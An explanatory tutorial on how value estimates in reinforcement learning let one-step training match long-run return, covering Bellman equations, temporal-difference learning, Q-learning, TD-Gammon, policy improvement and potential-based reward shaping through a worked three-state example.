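# How Value Estimates Turn Long-Term Return into One-Step Feedback

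## Returns, values and what it means to train on one step

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. Rewards often come late. A chess move can decide a game thirty moves later, and a robot that collects empty cans receives no reward while it drives back to its charger. Most reinforcement learning methods handle the delay with value functions, which give the total reward the agent can expect from a situation onward, or from an action in that situation onward. A developer with a good estimate of that total can use it to score single actions. An agent that maximises only the score of its next action may then do as well over the long run as one that plans ahead.

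Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), compares reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how pleased we are to be in a situation. A state with a low reward can still have a high value if states with high rewards regularly follow it, and the reverse can also be true. Rewards come more or less directly from the environment, but the agent has to estimate values from its observations and keep revising those estimates. Sutton and Barto consider the central role of value estimation arguably the most important lesson from six decades of reinforcement learning.

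### The decision problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. The outcome may be random, so a function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state and reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that affects future states and rewards. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting, and it gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

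A step can be short or long. The textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, allows actions as small as setting the voltage on a robot's motor and as large as deciding to go to graduate school. The choice matters for language models because they write in tokens (words or pieces of words) but interact with users and software tools in whole turns. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, ends a step wherever a reward arrives or the environment responds in a way that the policy could take into account. In one of its experiments, the first step is writing a set of software tests, so training on one step can mean training on a good deal of work.

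The reward defines the goal, and Sutton and Barto warn designers against putting anything else into it. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Advice about how to win belongs in the agent's initial policy or initial value function.

### Return and discounting

The agent's objective is the return: the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with less weight on later ones. The weight comes from the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If Gₜ is the return from time t, and Rₜ₊₁ the reward that follows the action at time t, then

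Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The discount factor also sets how much future rewards count. When γ is close to 1, distant rewards keep almost their full weight. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls an agent with that objective "myopic". This does no harm if actions affect only the immediate reward, but otherwise taking the best immediate reward can prevent the agent from getting larger ones later.

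For example, an agent might start in state S, where it can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right gives a reward of 0 and leads to state T. The only action in T gives a reward of 0 and leads to state U, where the only action gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, going left has a return of 1, while going right has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward, so it goes left. Going right has the higher return whenever 10γ² is greater than 1, which means γ is above about 0.32.

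### Values and advantages

The state-value function V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) defines the advantage of an action as Q(s, a) − V(s), the gain from taking that action once instead of following the policy at that step.

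In the example it is easiest to work backwards from the end, with γ = 0.9:

| Position | Next reward | Discounted value of the next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 10 | 0 (the episode ends) | V(U) = 10 |
| T | 0 | 0.9 × 10 | V(T) = 9 |
| S, going right | 0 | 0.9 × 9 | Q(S, right) = 8.1 |
| S, going left | 1 | 0 (the episode ends) | Q(S, left) = 1 |

The agent has no choice of action in T or U, so these four numbers are the same for every policy, but V(S) depends on the policy. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between left and right in S, V(S) is 4.55, halfway between 1 and 8.1, and the advantage is 3.55 for right and −3.55 for left. If the agent always goes right, V(S) is 8.1. The advantage of right is then 0, because the policy already takes it, and the advantage of left is −7.1.

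In larger problems Q depends on the policy too. Suppose T had a second exit that gave no reward, and the agent's policy took that exit 95 per cent of the time. V(T) would fall to 0.45 and Q(S, right) to about 0.41, so left would become the better choice for that agent. To interpret a value estimate, one therefore needs to know which future policy it assumes.

### The Bellman equations

Every line of the table adds the next reward to the discounted value of the next state. The general form of this rule is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a fixed policy π it reads

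V_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV_π(s′) ]

In this equation, a state's value equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might choose and the outcomes that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with an agent that moves at random on a grid of 25 cells, with γ = 0.9. The centre cell has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Moves between these cells give no reward, so the centre's value should be 0.9 times the average of its neighbours' values. This is 0.675, which rounds to 0.7.

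The best policy has value functions of its own, written V* and Q*. Their equations contain no policy. Where the equation for V_π averages over the policy's actions, the equations for the best policy take the maximum:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV*(s′) ]

Q*(s, a) = Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′) ]

In state S, V*(S) = max(1, 8.1) = 8.1. The grid shows how much a cell's value can depend on the policy. Any action in one special cell gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to a distant cell near the edge, where bumping into the boundary gives a reward of −1. Under a random policy, the special cell has a value of 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward. Under the best policy, the agent goes straight back and receives the reward of 10 every five steps, so the cell's value is 24.4.

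If a problem has finitely many states and γ is below 1, each of these equations has exactly one solution. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also starts from this property and derives its methods for estimating values and finding good policies from the Bellman equations. Solving the equations outright is seldom practical. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that finding V* for it would take the fastest computers of 2018 thousands of years. Programs therefore approximate the solutions, often with temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

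### One learner, two scores

In state S, a learner with γ = 0 learns to take whichever action has the higher score on that step, regardless of later scores. If the developer uses the reward as the score, left gets 1 and right gets 0, so the learner goes left. If the developer uses Q as the score, left gets 1 and right gets 8.1, so the same learner goes right. The 8.1 already includes the 10 at the end of the path, discounted for two steps of delay.

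Computer scientists call a choice "greedy" when it rests on local considerations alone, which ordinarily risks blocking something better later on. A policy that is greedy with respect to V* avoids this risk because V* already takes into account the rewards of all possible future behaviour. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, V* turns the best achievable long-term return "into a quantity that is locally and immediately available for each state". An agent that has only V* must still look one step ahead, which requires knowing where each action leads. An agent that has Q* can skip the look-ahead and pick the action with the largest value, but it needs a bigger table or network, with an entry for every pair of state and action.

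A learner trained on a score of this kind should use γ = 0. If it treats Q as an ordinary reward and adds it up over time, it counts the same future rewards several times. Along the right-hand path the Q-scores are 8.1, 9 and 10, and their discounted sum is 8.1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 24.3, three times the true return. In the original example this mistake is harmless because right is the better action anyway. But if the reward for left is raised to 10, left becomes the better action, by 10 to 8.1. The learner with γ = 0 then chooses left, while the learner that sums its scores compares 10 with 24.3 and goes right.

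Reward functions that people write, or that a system learns from people, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even a slight mixture causes an agent that optimises the mixed reward to do very poorly by the true one. The chess designer made the same error, which is why it matters whether a number is a reward or a value.

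### Critics and overseers

Farquhar and colleagues call training "myopic optimisation" when it gives an action credit only for its own immediate score. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the next reward plus the expected value of everything after it. Myopic optimisation drops the second term, which amounts to setting γ = 0. The term describes only the training, so the resulting agent may still reason about distant consequences. Language models, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

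If the optimisation does not look ahead, useful foresight has to come largely from the evaluator, whatever produces the scores. One common evaluator is a critic, a value estimate learned from rewards, and several current methods for training language-model agents rely on one. *VETTA* (2026) describes a critic with two outputs, one estimating the value of the situation before the model writes a response and the other before each token. The method combines the advantages from both levels to adjust the model's choice of tokens. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, observed that a critic's values stay fairly level within a turn and change mostly between turns, so they estimate an advantage for the whole turn and then divide the credit among its tokens.

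According to *GraphHCA* (2026), training a critic for a large language model is costly, and it is unstable when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. Some developers therefore estimate advantages by comparing sampled attempts instead of using a critic.

The other kind of evaluator is an overseer, a person or a model standing in for a person, who approves or disapproves of single actions. Farquhar and colleagues score each step by adding the immediate reward to an approval, a number for how much the overseer thinks the action has improved future prospects. The approval may come from human ratings, a hand-written rule, another model, or even a slow process such as a prediction market. In state S, an overseer who knows what lies beyond T could reproduce Q exactly by adding an approval of 8.1 to the reward of 0 for going right. An overseer who doesn't know about U might add nothing,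 and the agent would go left.

Critics and overseers can produce the same number in S in different ways. A critic learns from the rewards that followed earlier actions, so it can come to assign high value to a strategy that no person understands, provided the strategy earns high reward. Even if the policy receives feedback one action at a time, the system as a whole still optimises over the long run through the critic. An overseer approves of actions it expects to turn out well, which keeps the agent closer to plans the overseer can understand but may also make it miss some good ones.

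The example in S has exact scores and only one decision, whereas real training has inexact scores and many decisions. This raises three questions. When does training on one-step scores lead to the same behaviour as optimising the whole return? How do errors in the scores grow and affect decisions, given that many real choices are much closer than the two actions in S, whose scores differ by 7.1? And is it useful to call an agent short-sighted if it learned to go right from a score of 8.1, when the evaluator that produced the score was not short-sighted?

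## How temporal-difference learning builds a value estimate

The values of S, T and U in the earlier example came from working backwards from the end, which requires knowing where each action leads and what reward it gives. An agent rarely knows this in advance. Temporal-difference (TD) learning learns the same values from experience by correcting one estimate after each step.

### A single update

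The simplest version, TD(0), estimates the values of the policy that the agent is following. It keeps a table with one number V(s) for each state. The numbers can start anywhere, for instance at zero, but the value of the end of an episode stays fixed at zero. Each update takes in one transition, which consists of the state s that the agent was in, the reward r and the next state s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

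The sum r + γV(s′) is the target. It estimates the same quantity as V(s), but one step later, when the agent has received the reward and knows the next state. The difference in the square brackets is the TD error, written δ. A positive error means that the step went better than V(s) predicted. The step size α (0 < α ≤ 1) sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. With α = 1 the target replaces the old estimate, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target. The update changes only V(s), and the learner can then discard the transition.

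Because the target contains V(s′), which is itself a learned estimate, the method bootstraps. In the words of *Reinforcement Learning*, TD methods "learn a guess from a guess". Suppose the agent always goes right from S, with γ = 0.9, α = 1 and a table full of zeros:

| After episode | V(S) | V(T) | V(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

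In the first episode, the steps out of S and T give no reward and lead to states with an estimate of zero, so their TD errors are zero. The step out of U gives a reward of 10, and V(U) becomes 10. In the second episode, the update for S still uses an estimate of zero for T, but the target for T is now 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the third, the target for S is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. After that, every TD error is zero and the table satisfies the Bellman equation.

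The effect of the reward moves back one state per episode, so on a path of 100 states the first state's estimate would not change until the hundredth episode. A smaller step size also weakens the effect at each step back. With α = 0.5, V(S) is only about 1.01 after three episodes. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, noted that a learner can avoid the delay by updating U first, then T, then S. But it must then store the whole episode and wait for it to end. Small step sizes help when outcomes are random. If U gave a reward of 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, V(U) would jump between 0 and 20 with α = 1, while a small α would keep it near the average of 10.

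### Monte Carlo, n-step and TD(λ) targets

A Monte Carlo method does without bootstrapping. It waits until the episode is over and uses the actual return as the target:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [ Gₜ − V(sₜ) ]

*Reinforcement Learning* compares the two methods using the example of a drive home from work. The driver expects the journey to take 30 minutes, reaches the car to find it raining, makes good time on the highway and then gets stuck behind a truck. The reward for each leg is the number of minutes it takes, with no discounting, so the value at any point in the drive is the expected time remaining.

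| Moment | Minutes elapsed | Predicted minutes to go | Monte Carlo error | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | +13 | +10 |
| Reaching the car | 5 | 35 | +3 | −5 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 15 | +8 | +5 |
| Behind the truck | 30 | 10 | +3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The driver gets home after 43 minutes. The Monte Carlo errors compare each prediction with that outcome, so the driver cannot calculate any of them before arriving. Each TD error compares a prediction with the next one and is available at the next moment. The TD errors from any moment onward add up to the Monte Carlo error at that moment. For the office, 10 − 5 + 5 + 3 + 0 = 13. With discounting, and as long as the table does not change during the episode, the general rule is

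Gₜ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

A Monte Carlo update therefore uses the delay behind the truck to adjust every earlier prediction, whereas TD(0) uses it to adjust only the prediction made just before the truck appeared.

Between these extremes lie n-step targets, which use n actual rewards and then an estimate:

Gₜ:ₜ₊ₙ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

The n-step target is the TD(0) target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo return when the n steps reach the end of the episode. In the example, three-step targets would set V(S) to 8.1 after one episode.

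TD(λ) avoids choosing one n by averaging all the n-step targets. The parameter λ, from 0 to 1, sets how quickly the weights fall as n grows:

Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ) [ Gₜ:ₜ₊₁ + λGₜ:ₜ₊₂ + λ²Gₜ:ₜ₊₃ + … ]

Only the one-step target counts when λ = 0, and the weight moves to the full return as λ approaches 1. A learner can update without waiting for all these targets by keeping a number called an eligibility trace for each state. The trace goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by the factor γλ at every step. Each new TD error then changes the value estimates of all states in proportion to their traces, which closely approximates the average in the formula. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the error of 10 at U in the first episode raises V(U) by 10, V(T) by 4.5 and V(S) by about 2.03.

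### Variance and bias

The choice of target trades variance against bias. A Monte Carlo target depends on every chance event up to the end of the episode, so targets for the same state can differ widely, and the learner needs many episodes to average them out. But the target is correct on average, whatever the current value estimates are. A TD(0) target depends on the chance events of only one step, but any error in V(s′) passes into V(s).

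Sutton illustrated the advantage of bootstrapping with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90 per cent of the time. In a new game the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one and wins anyway. A Monte Carlo learner associates the unfamiliar position with winning, while TD(0) associates it with the bad position and so with a likely loss, which is the sounder conclusion if the win was luck. Sutton also noted that the final outcome is the better guide if the bad position always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the unfamiliar one. The bad position is then not a Markov state, because what follows depends on how the player got there.

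Sutton's experiment used a row of seven states, A to G. Each walk began in the middle, moved left or right with equal probability, and ended with outcome 0 at A or 1 at G. The learner had to estimate the chance of ending at G from each of the five states in between, which rises from 1/6 at B to 5/6 at F. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks and compared seven values of λ. When the learner went through each set repeatedly until its estimates settled, λ = 0 gave the lowest average error and λ = 1 the highest. The gap was modest, since the corrected plot in the journal's *Erratum* spans only 0.19 to 0.25, but it was large compared with the standard error of about 0.01. When the learner went through each set only once, λ = 1 was again the worst, but the best value was near 0.3 instead of 0, partly, Sutton thought, because TD(0) is slow to pass information back to earlier states.

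The first result is surprising because training on final outcomes gives the closest fit to the walks in the training set. *Reinforcement Learning* explains it with a batch of eight episodes. One starts in state A, moves to B and ends, with no reward at either step. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Both methods estimate V(B) as 0.75. Monte Carlo estimates V(A) as 0, the only return observed from A. TD(0), run repeatedly over the batch, estimates V(A) as 0.75 because the one visit to A led to B with no reward. The Monte Carlo estimate for A has no error on the batch, but 0.75 should predict new episodes better if the states are Markov. In general, TD(0) on a fixed batch converges to the values that would be correct if the observed transition frequencies and average rewards were the true ones.

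### SARSA and Q-learning

To choose actions without looking ahead, an agent needs estimates of Q instead of V. SARSA, whose name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, applies the TD update to pairs of state and action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the highest estimate in the next state instead, whichever action the agent goes on to take:

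Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The difference matters because learning agents explore, sometimes taking an action that looks worse in order to learn more about it. SARSA estimates the return of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration, while Q-learning estimates the return of a greedy policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

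In a grid experiment in *Reinforcement Learning*, a cliff lies between the start and the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Q-learning and SARSA both chose a random action 10 per cent of the time. Q-learning learned values that were correct for an agent that never explores, so its agent took the shortest path, right along the edge, and occasionally fell off because of its random moves. SARSA's values accounted for such falls, so its agent took a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward during training.

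*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a smaller example, with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. In one state, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9 if the agent never explores. If it explores half the time, it will sometimes make a move that lowers its return after going right, and going left becomes the better choice, worth 58.8 compared with 58.6 for going right.

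The same thing can happen in S. Suppose again that T has a second exit that gives no reward, and that the agent's policy takes this exit 95 per cent of the time. SARSA's estimate for going right in S then settles around 0.41, while Q-learning's settles at 8.1 from the same transitions. Going left is worth 1, so an agent that picks the action with the higher estimate in S goes left with SARSA's estimates and right with Q-learning's.

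The same score can also represent different futures. A score of 4.05 for going right could come from SARSA with a policy that half the time takes the second exit and misses the reward of 10 in U. It could also come from Q-learning in a version of the problem where the reward in U is only 5. A learner trained on the score alone would respond to both the same way.

### When the estimates converge

For a fixed policy and a table of values, TD(0) converges to the true values of that policy. With a small enough constant step size it does so only on average, and the individual estimates keep fluctuating with the latest episodes. For the estimates themselves to settle, with probability 1, the agent must keep visiting every state and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate:

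Σ αₖ = ∞ and Σ αₖ² < ∞

The first condition keeps the updates large enough, in total, to overcome any starting guess. The second makes them shrink fast enough for the noise to die out. The rule αₖ = 1/k, where k counts the visits to a state, satisfies both conditions, but a constant step size violates the second.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning converges to Q* with probability 1 under similar conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, the rewards must be bounded, and the table must have a separate entry for every state-action pair. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with step sizes for each pair that satisfy the two conditions above. The discount factor must be below 1, or it can equal 1 if every course of action eventually ends. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, it can behave in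 any way while it learns, even randomly.

SARSA needs a further condition because its estimates depend on that behaviour. Singh and colleagues proved that it converges to Q* if the policy also becomes greedy in the limit. An agent can meet both conditions by exploring with probability c/n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Exploration then fades slowly enough that the agent still tries every action infinitely often.

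These theorems describe what happens in the limit, not how long learning takes to get there. As of 2018, nobody had proved whether TD or Monte Carlo methods converge faster in general, although TD methods had usually been faster in practice on problems with random outcomes. The theorems for Q-learning and SARSA also assume that values are stored in a table, and learning can become unstable when a neural network replaces the table.

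### From checkers to backgammon

The earliest well-known use of the idea predates this theory. In 1955, Arthur Samuel completed a checkers program that learned from its own games, and he demonstrated it on television the next year. The program moved its evaluation of each position towards a value it got by searching ahead from the position one full move later.

Samuel's program had no reward for winning. He gave a fixed, large weight to having more pieces than the opponent and hoped that this would keep the evaluations meaningful, but it didn't guarantee that they would be. A function that gives every position the same value is consistent from one move to the next, and Samuel recognised this danger. During long runs of self-play the program got worse, and he had to set its largest weight back to zero before it improved again. *Reinforcement Learning* suggests that it may have drifted into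 evaluations that agreed with one another but had little to do with winning. In TD(0), the rewards and the fixed zero at the end of an episode prevent this. Without the 10 in U, the table of zeros in the example would already have been consistent, and the agent would have had nothing to learn.

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used a neural network to estimate the expected outcome of a position. After each roll of the dice, it scored the position that each of around 20 legal moves would produce and played the move with the highest score. The program played both sides and applied TD(λ) after every move, with the actual result as the target at the end of the game. Tesauro (1995) recounted in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that the network began with random weights and that its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play.

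A version with no built-in knowledge of strategy came to play about as well as Neurogammon, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. This took 200,000 games according to Tesauro and about 300,000 according to *Reinforcement Learning*. He then added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, such as measures of how strong a blockade is, and tested the later versions against leading human players:

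| Version | Training games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and others | lost 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | various grandmasters | lost 7 points over 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | lost 1 point over 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | won 6 points over 20 games |

The matches were short and the game uses dice, so luck may have affected the results. From version 2.0 the program also searched further ahead, so better value estimates do not account for all of the improvement. Version 1.0 is a better test of one-step choice because it considered only the positions it could reach with the current roll, and any longer foresight had to come from the value estimate. It lost only about a quarter of a point per game to some of the best players in the world.

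Changes in expert play are further evidence of TD-Gammon's strength. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 with a move that risked an early hit. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher. A few top players tried that move with success, and by 1995 it had almost entirely replaced the old one in tournaments.

TD-Gammon played this well even though its estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is often larger than the difference between a good move and a bad one. Tesauro explained that the candidate positions on any turn are similar, so the network's estimates for them are off by similar amounts and still rank them correctly.

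### What the estimate contains

The convergence proof by Watkins and Dayan uses an imagined deck of cards to show exactly what a Q-learning table contains at any moment. The agent records each step's state, action, reward, next state and step size on a card, and stacks the cards in order on top of a bottom card that holds its starting guesses. A player can then use the deck to simulate a future. To take action a in state s, the player searches down from the top for the first card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card and chooses another action, using only the cards further down. On tails, the player keeps searching down the deck for a matching card. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting guess, and the game ends.

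Watkins and Dayan proved that the current estimate Q(s, a) is exactly the expected discounted return of taking action a in state s in this game, if the player plays optimally from then on. The estimates converge because the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach the real ones as the deck grows.

A value estimate therefore combines outcomes that the agent has already experienced with what remains of its earlier guesses. With a step size of 0.5, V(U) is 8.75 after three visits, which is seven eighths of the observed 10 plus one eighth of the original zero. Q-learning can assign a high value to a path that the agent has never followed from beginning to end, because one card may record the step from S to T and another, from a different occasion, the step from T to U. But every step in the path must have been recorded, and an action that the agent has never tried keeps its starting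 guess.

The range of experience also matters. Tesauro thought the dice helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions. He warned that in a game without chance, a program that plays itself might see only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks consistent within them.

The estimate also lags behind changes in the world. Suppose the reward in U drops from 10 to 0 after the agent has learned the values in the first table. V(S) is still 8.1 after the episode in which the agent first reaches U and receives no reward. With α = 1, V(U) falls to zero in that episode, V(T) in the next and V(S) in the one after.

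## When the best next step is also the best long-run choice

The learner that went right in S was choosing greedily on Q*. In any decision problem with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, choosing this way earns the highest possible return, however long the task lasts. An agent that chooses greedily on the Q-values of some other policy does at least as well as that policy but may fall far short of the best one.

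### Greedy choice on Q*

Let g be the policy that takes an action with the highest Q* in every state. V*(s) is the highest Q* in state s, so it is also the Q* of the action that g takes:

V*(s) = Q*(s, g(s)) = E[ r + γV*(s′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible rewards and next states. Since g also takes the best action in s′, the same equation holds for V*(s′). Substituting it gives two actual rewards plus γ² times the value of the state that follows them. After n substitutions, V*(s) equals the expected discounted sum of the first n rewards under g, plus γⁿ times the expected value of the state reached after them. The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving the expected return of g. So the expected return of g from every state s is V*(s), the highest any policy can achieve.

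The proof requires exact scores and a greedy choice in every state the agent reaches. Farquhar and colleagues apply it to overseers. If an overseer's approval of each action equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy, training on single steps produces an optimal policy. They call this an "existence proof" because it doesn't show how an overseer could determine those approvals.

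### Improving on a policy

Now suppose the scores are Q_π, the values of an ordinary policy π, and g is greedy on those. V_π(s) is the average of Q_π over the actions that π might take. A maximum is never below an average, so

V_π(s) ≤ Q_π(s, g(s)) = E[ r + γV_π(s′) ]

The right-hand side is the return from following g for one step and π afterwards. The same inequality holds in s′, so following g for two steps is at least as good as following it for one, three at least as good as two, and so on. In the limit the agent always follows g, and its return is at least V_π(s) from every state. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this result, the policy improvement theorem, means one-step training on an expert's values does at least as well as perfect imitation of the expert, and can do better.

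However, it may not reach the optimum. In the version of the example where T has a second, worthless exit, the original policy chooses by coin toss in S and takes the worthless exit from T 95 per cent of the time.

| Action | Q under the original policy | Q after one improvement |
|---|---|---|
| S, going left | 1 | 1 |
| S, going right | 0.405 | 8.1 |
| T, going on to U | 9 | 9 |
| T, taking the exit | 0 | 0 |

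The policy that is greedy on the original values goes left from S and continues from T to U. This raises V(T) from 0.45 to 9 and V(S) from about 0.70 to 1. But an agent starting in S still gets 1 when it could get 8.1, because the score for going right was based on the old behaviour in T. If the developer recalculates Q for the improved policy, going right scores 8.1, and a second greedy choice gives the best policy.

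Repeating these two steps is called policy iteration. It ends because there are finitely many ways to assign one action to each state, and every round before the last improves the policy in at least one state. When greedy choices no longer improve the policy, its values satisfy the Bellman equation for V*, so the policy is optimal.

The original values in the table satisfy the Bellman equation for the original policy, so a TD learner following that policy would have an average TD error of zero. They don't satisfy the equation for the best policy, which requires V(T) to be 9, the larger of 9 and 0, instead of 0.45. A critic can therefore converge fully and still give scores that lead a one-step learner to go left. An average TD error of zero shows that the critic's values are right for the policy it is evaluating, which may be a poor one.

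### How advantages add up

The performance difference lemma makes the gap between two policies exact. Researchers usually credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent switches from an old policy to a new one, its return changes by the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the path that the new policy takes:

V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = E_new[ A_old(s₀, a₀) + γA_old(s₁, a₁) + γ²A_old(s₂, a₂) + … ]

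*Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves this by writing each advantage as the expected value of r + γV_old(s′) − V_old(s). In the discounted sum, each step's γV_old(s′) cancels the next step's −V_old(s). This leaves only the rewards, which add up to V_new(s₀), and the first −V_old(s₀). *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) shows that the cancellation works for any function in place of V_old. The same cancellation makes TD errors add up to the Monte Carlo error in the drive home.

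In the example, the best policy goes right in S, where the original policy's advantage for that move is 0.405 − 0.7025, or about −0.30. From T it goes to U, with an advantage of 9 − 0.45 = 8.55. U adds nothing because there is no choice there. The discounted sum is −0.30 + 0.9 × 8.55, or about 7.40, which is the difference between the best policy's value in S, 8.1, and the original policy's, 0.70.

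The best policy thus begins with an action that has a negative advantage under the original policy. A learner trained on these advantages with γ = 0 won't take that action, because it picks the action with the largest advantage in each state. It ignores that its action in S determines whether it reaches T, where it could gain 8.55.

This conflict disappears when the advantages are those of the best policy. In every state, the best actions then have zero advantage and all others have negative advantage. The sum of advantages therefore can't exceed zero, and greedy choice reaches that maximum by making every term zero. Choosing a worse action now can't be justified by a positive advantage later, because no state has one.

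The lemma sums the old policy's advantages over the states that the new policy visits. A developer who checks advantages only in states the old policy visited may therefore misjudge a new policy that visits different ones. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes the sum as 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage over the new policy's states, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. With γ = 0.99, an average advantage of 0.01 per step raises the return by 1.

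### Reward shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress to speed up learning, which can change what the best policy is. Klassen (2016), a lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. With no discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than one that arrives. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem with a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded driving towards the goal without penalising driving away from it, and the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

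Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the original paper, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for the end of the episode. Each transition then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the bicycle's path, a step back now loses the 3 that a step forward gained, so riding in circles earns no bonus. To see that the best policy never changes, subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q* and rearrange:

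Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + F + γ max_{a′} ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the problem with the shaped reward r + F, and its solution is Q* − Φ. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, so their ranking stays the same. The same subtraction applies to the values of any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of change, except rescaling the rewards by a positive factor, can make a worse policy optimal in some decision problem. Further changes may be safe if the designer knows more about the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

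Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but V* does much more. In the original example, it gives these rewards:

| Step | Reward | Discounted V* of the next state | V* of the current state | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, going right | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| S, going left | 1 | 0 | 8.1 | −7.1 |
| T | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| U | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The shaped reward of an action is, on average, its advantage under the best policy. A learner with γ = 0 goes right because 0 is greater than −7.1, without needing to look past the next step.

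These scores are also safer than Q*, which can mislead a learner that adds up its scores over time. In the variant where going left gives a reward of 10, V*(S) is 10, so the shaped rewards at S are 0 for left and −1.9 for right. The later shaped rewards on the right-hand path are zero, so a learner goes left whether or not it adds up the rewards.

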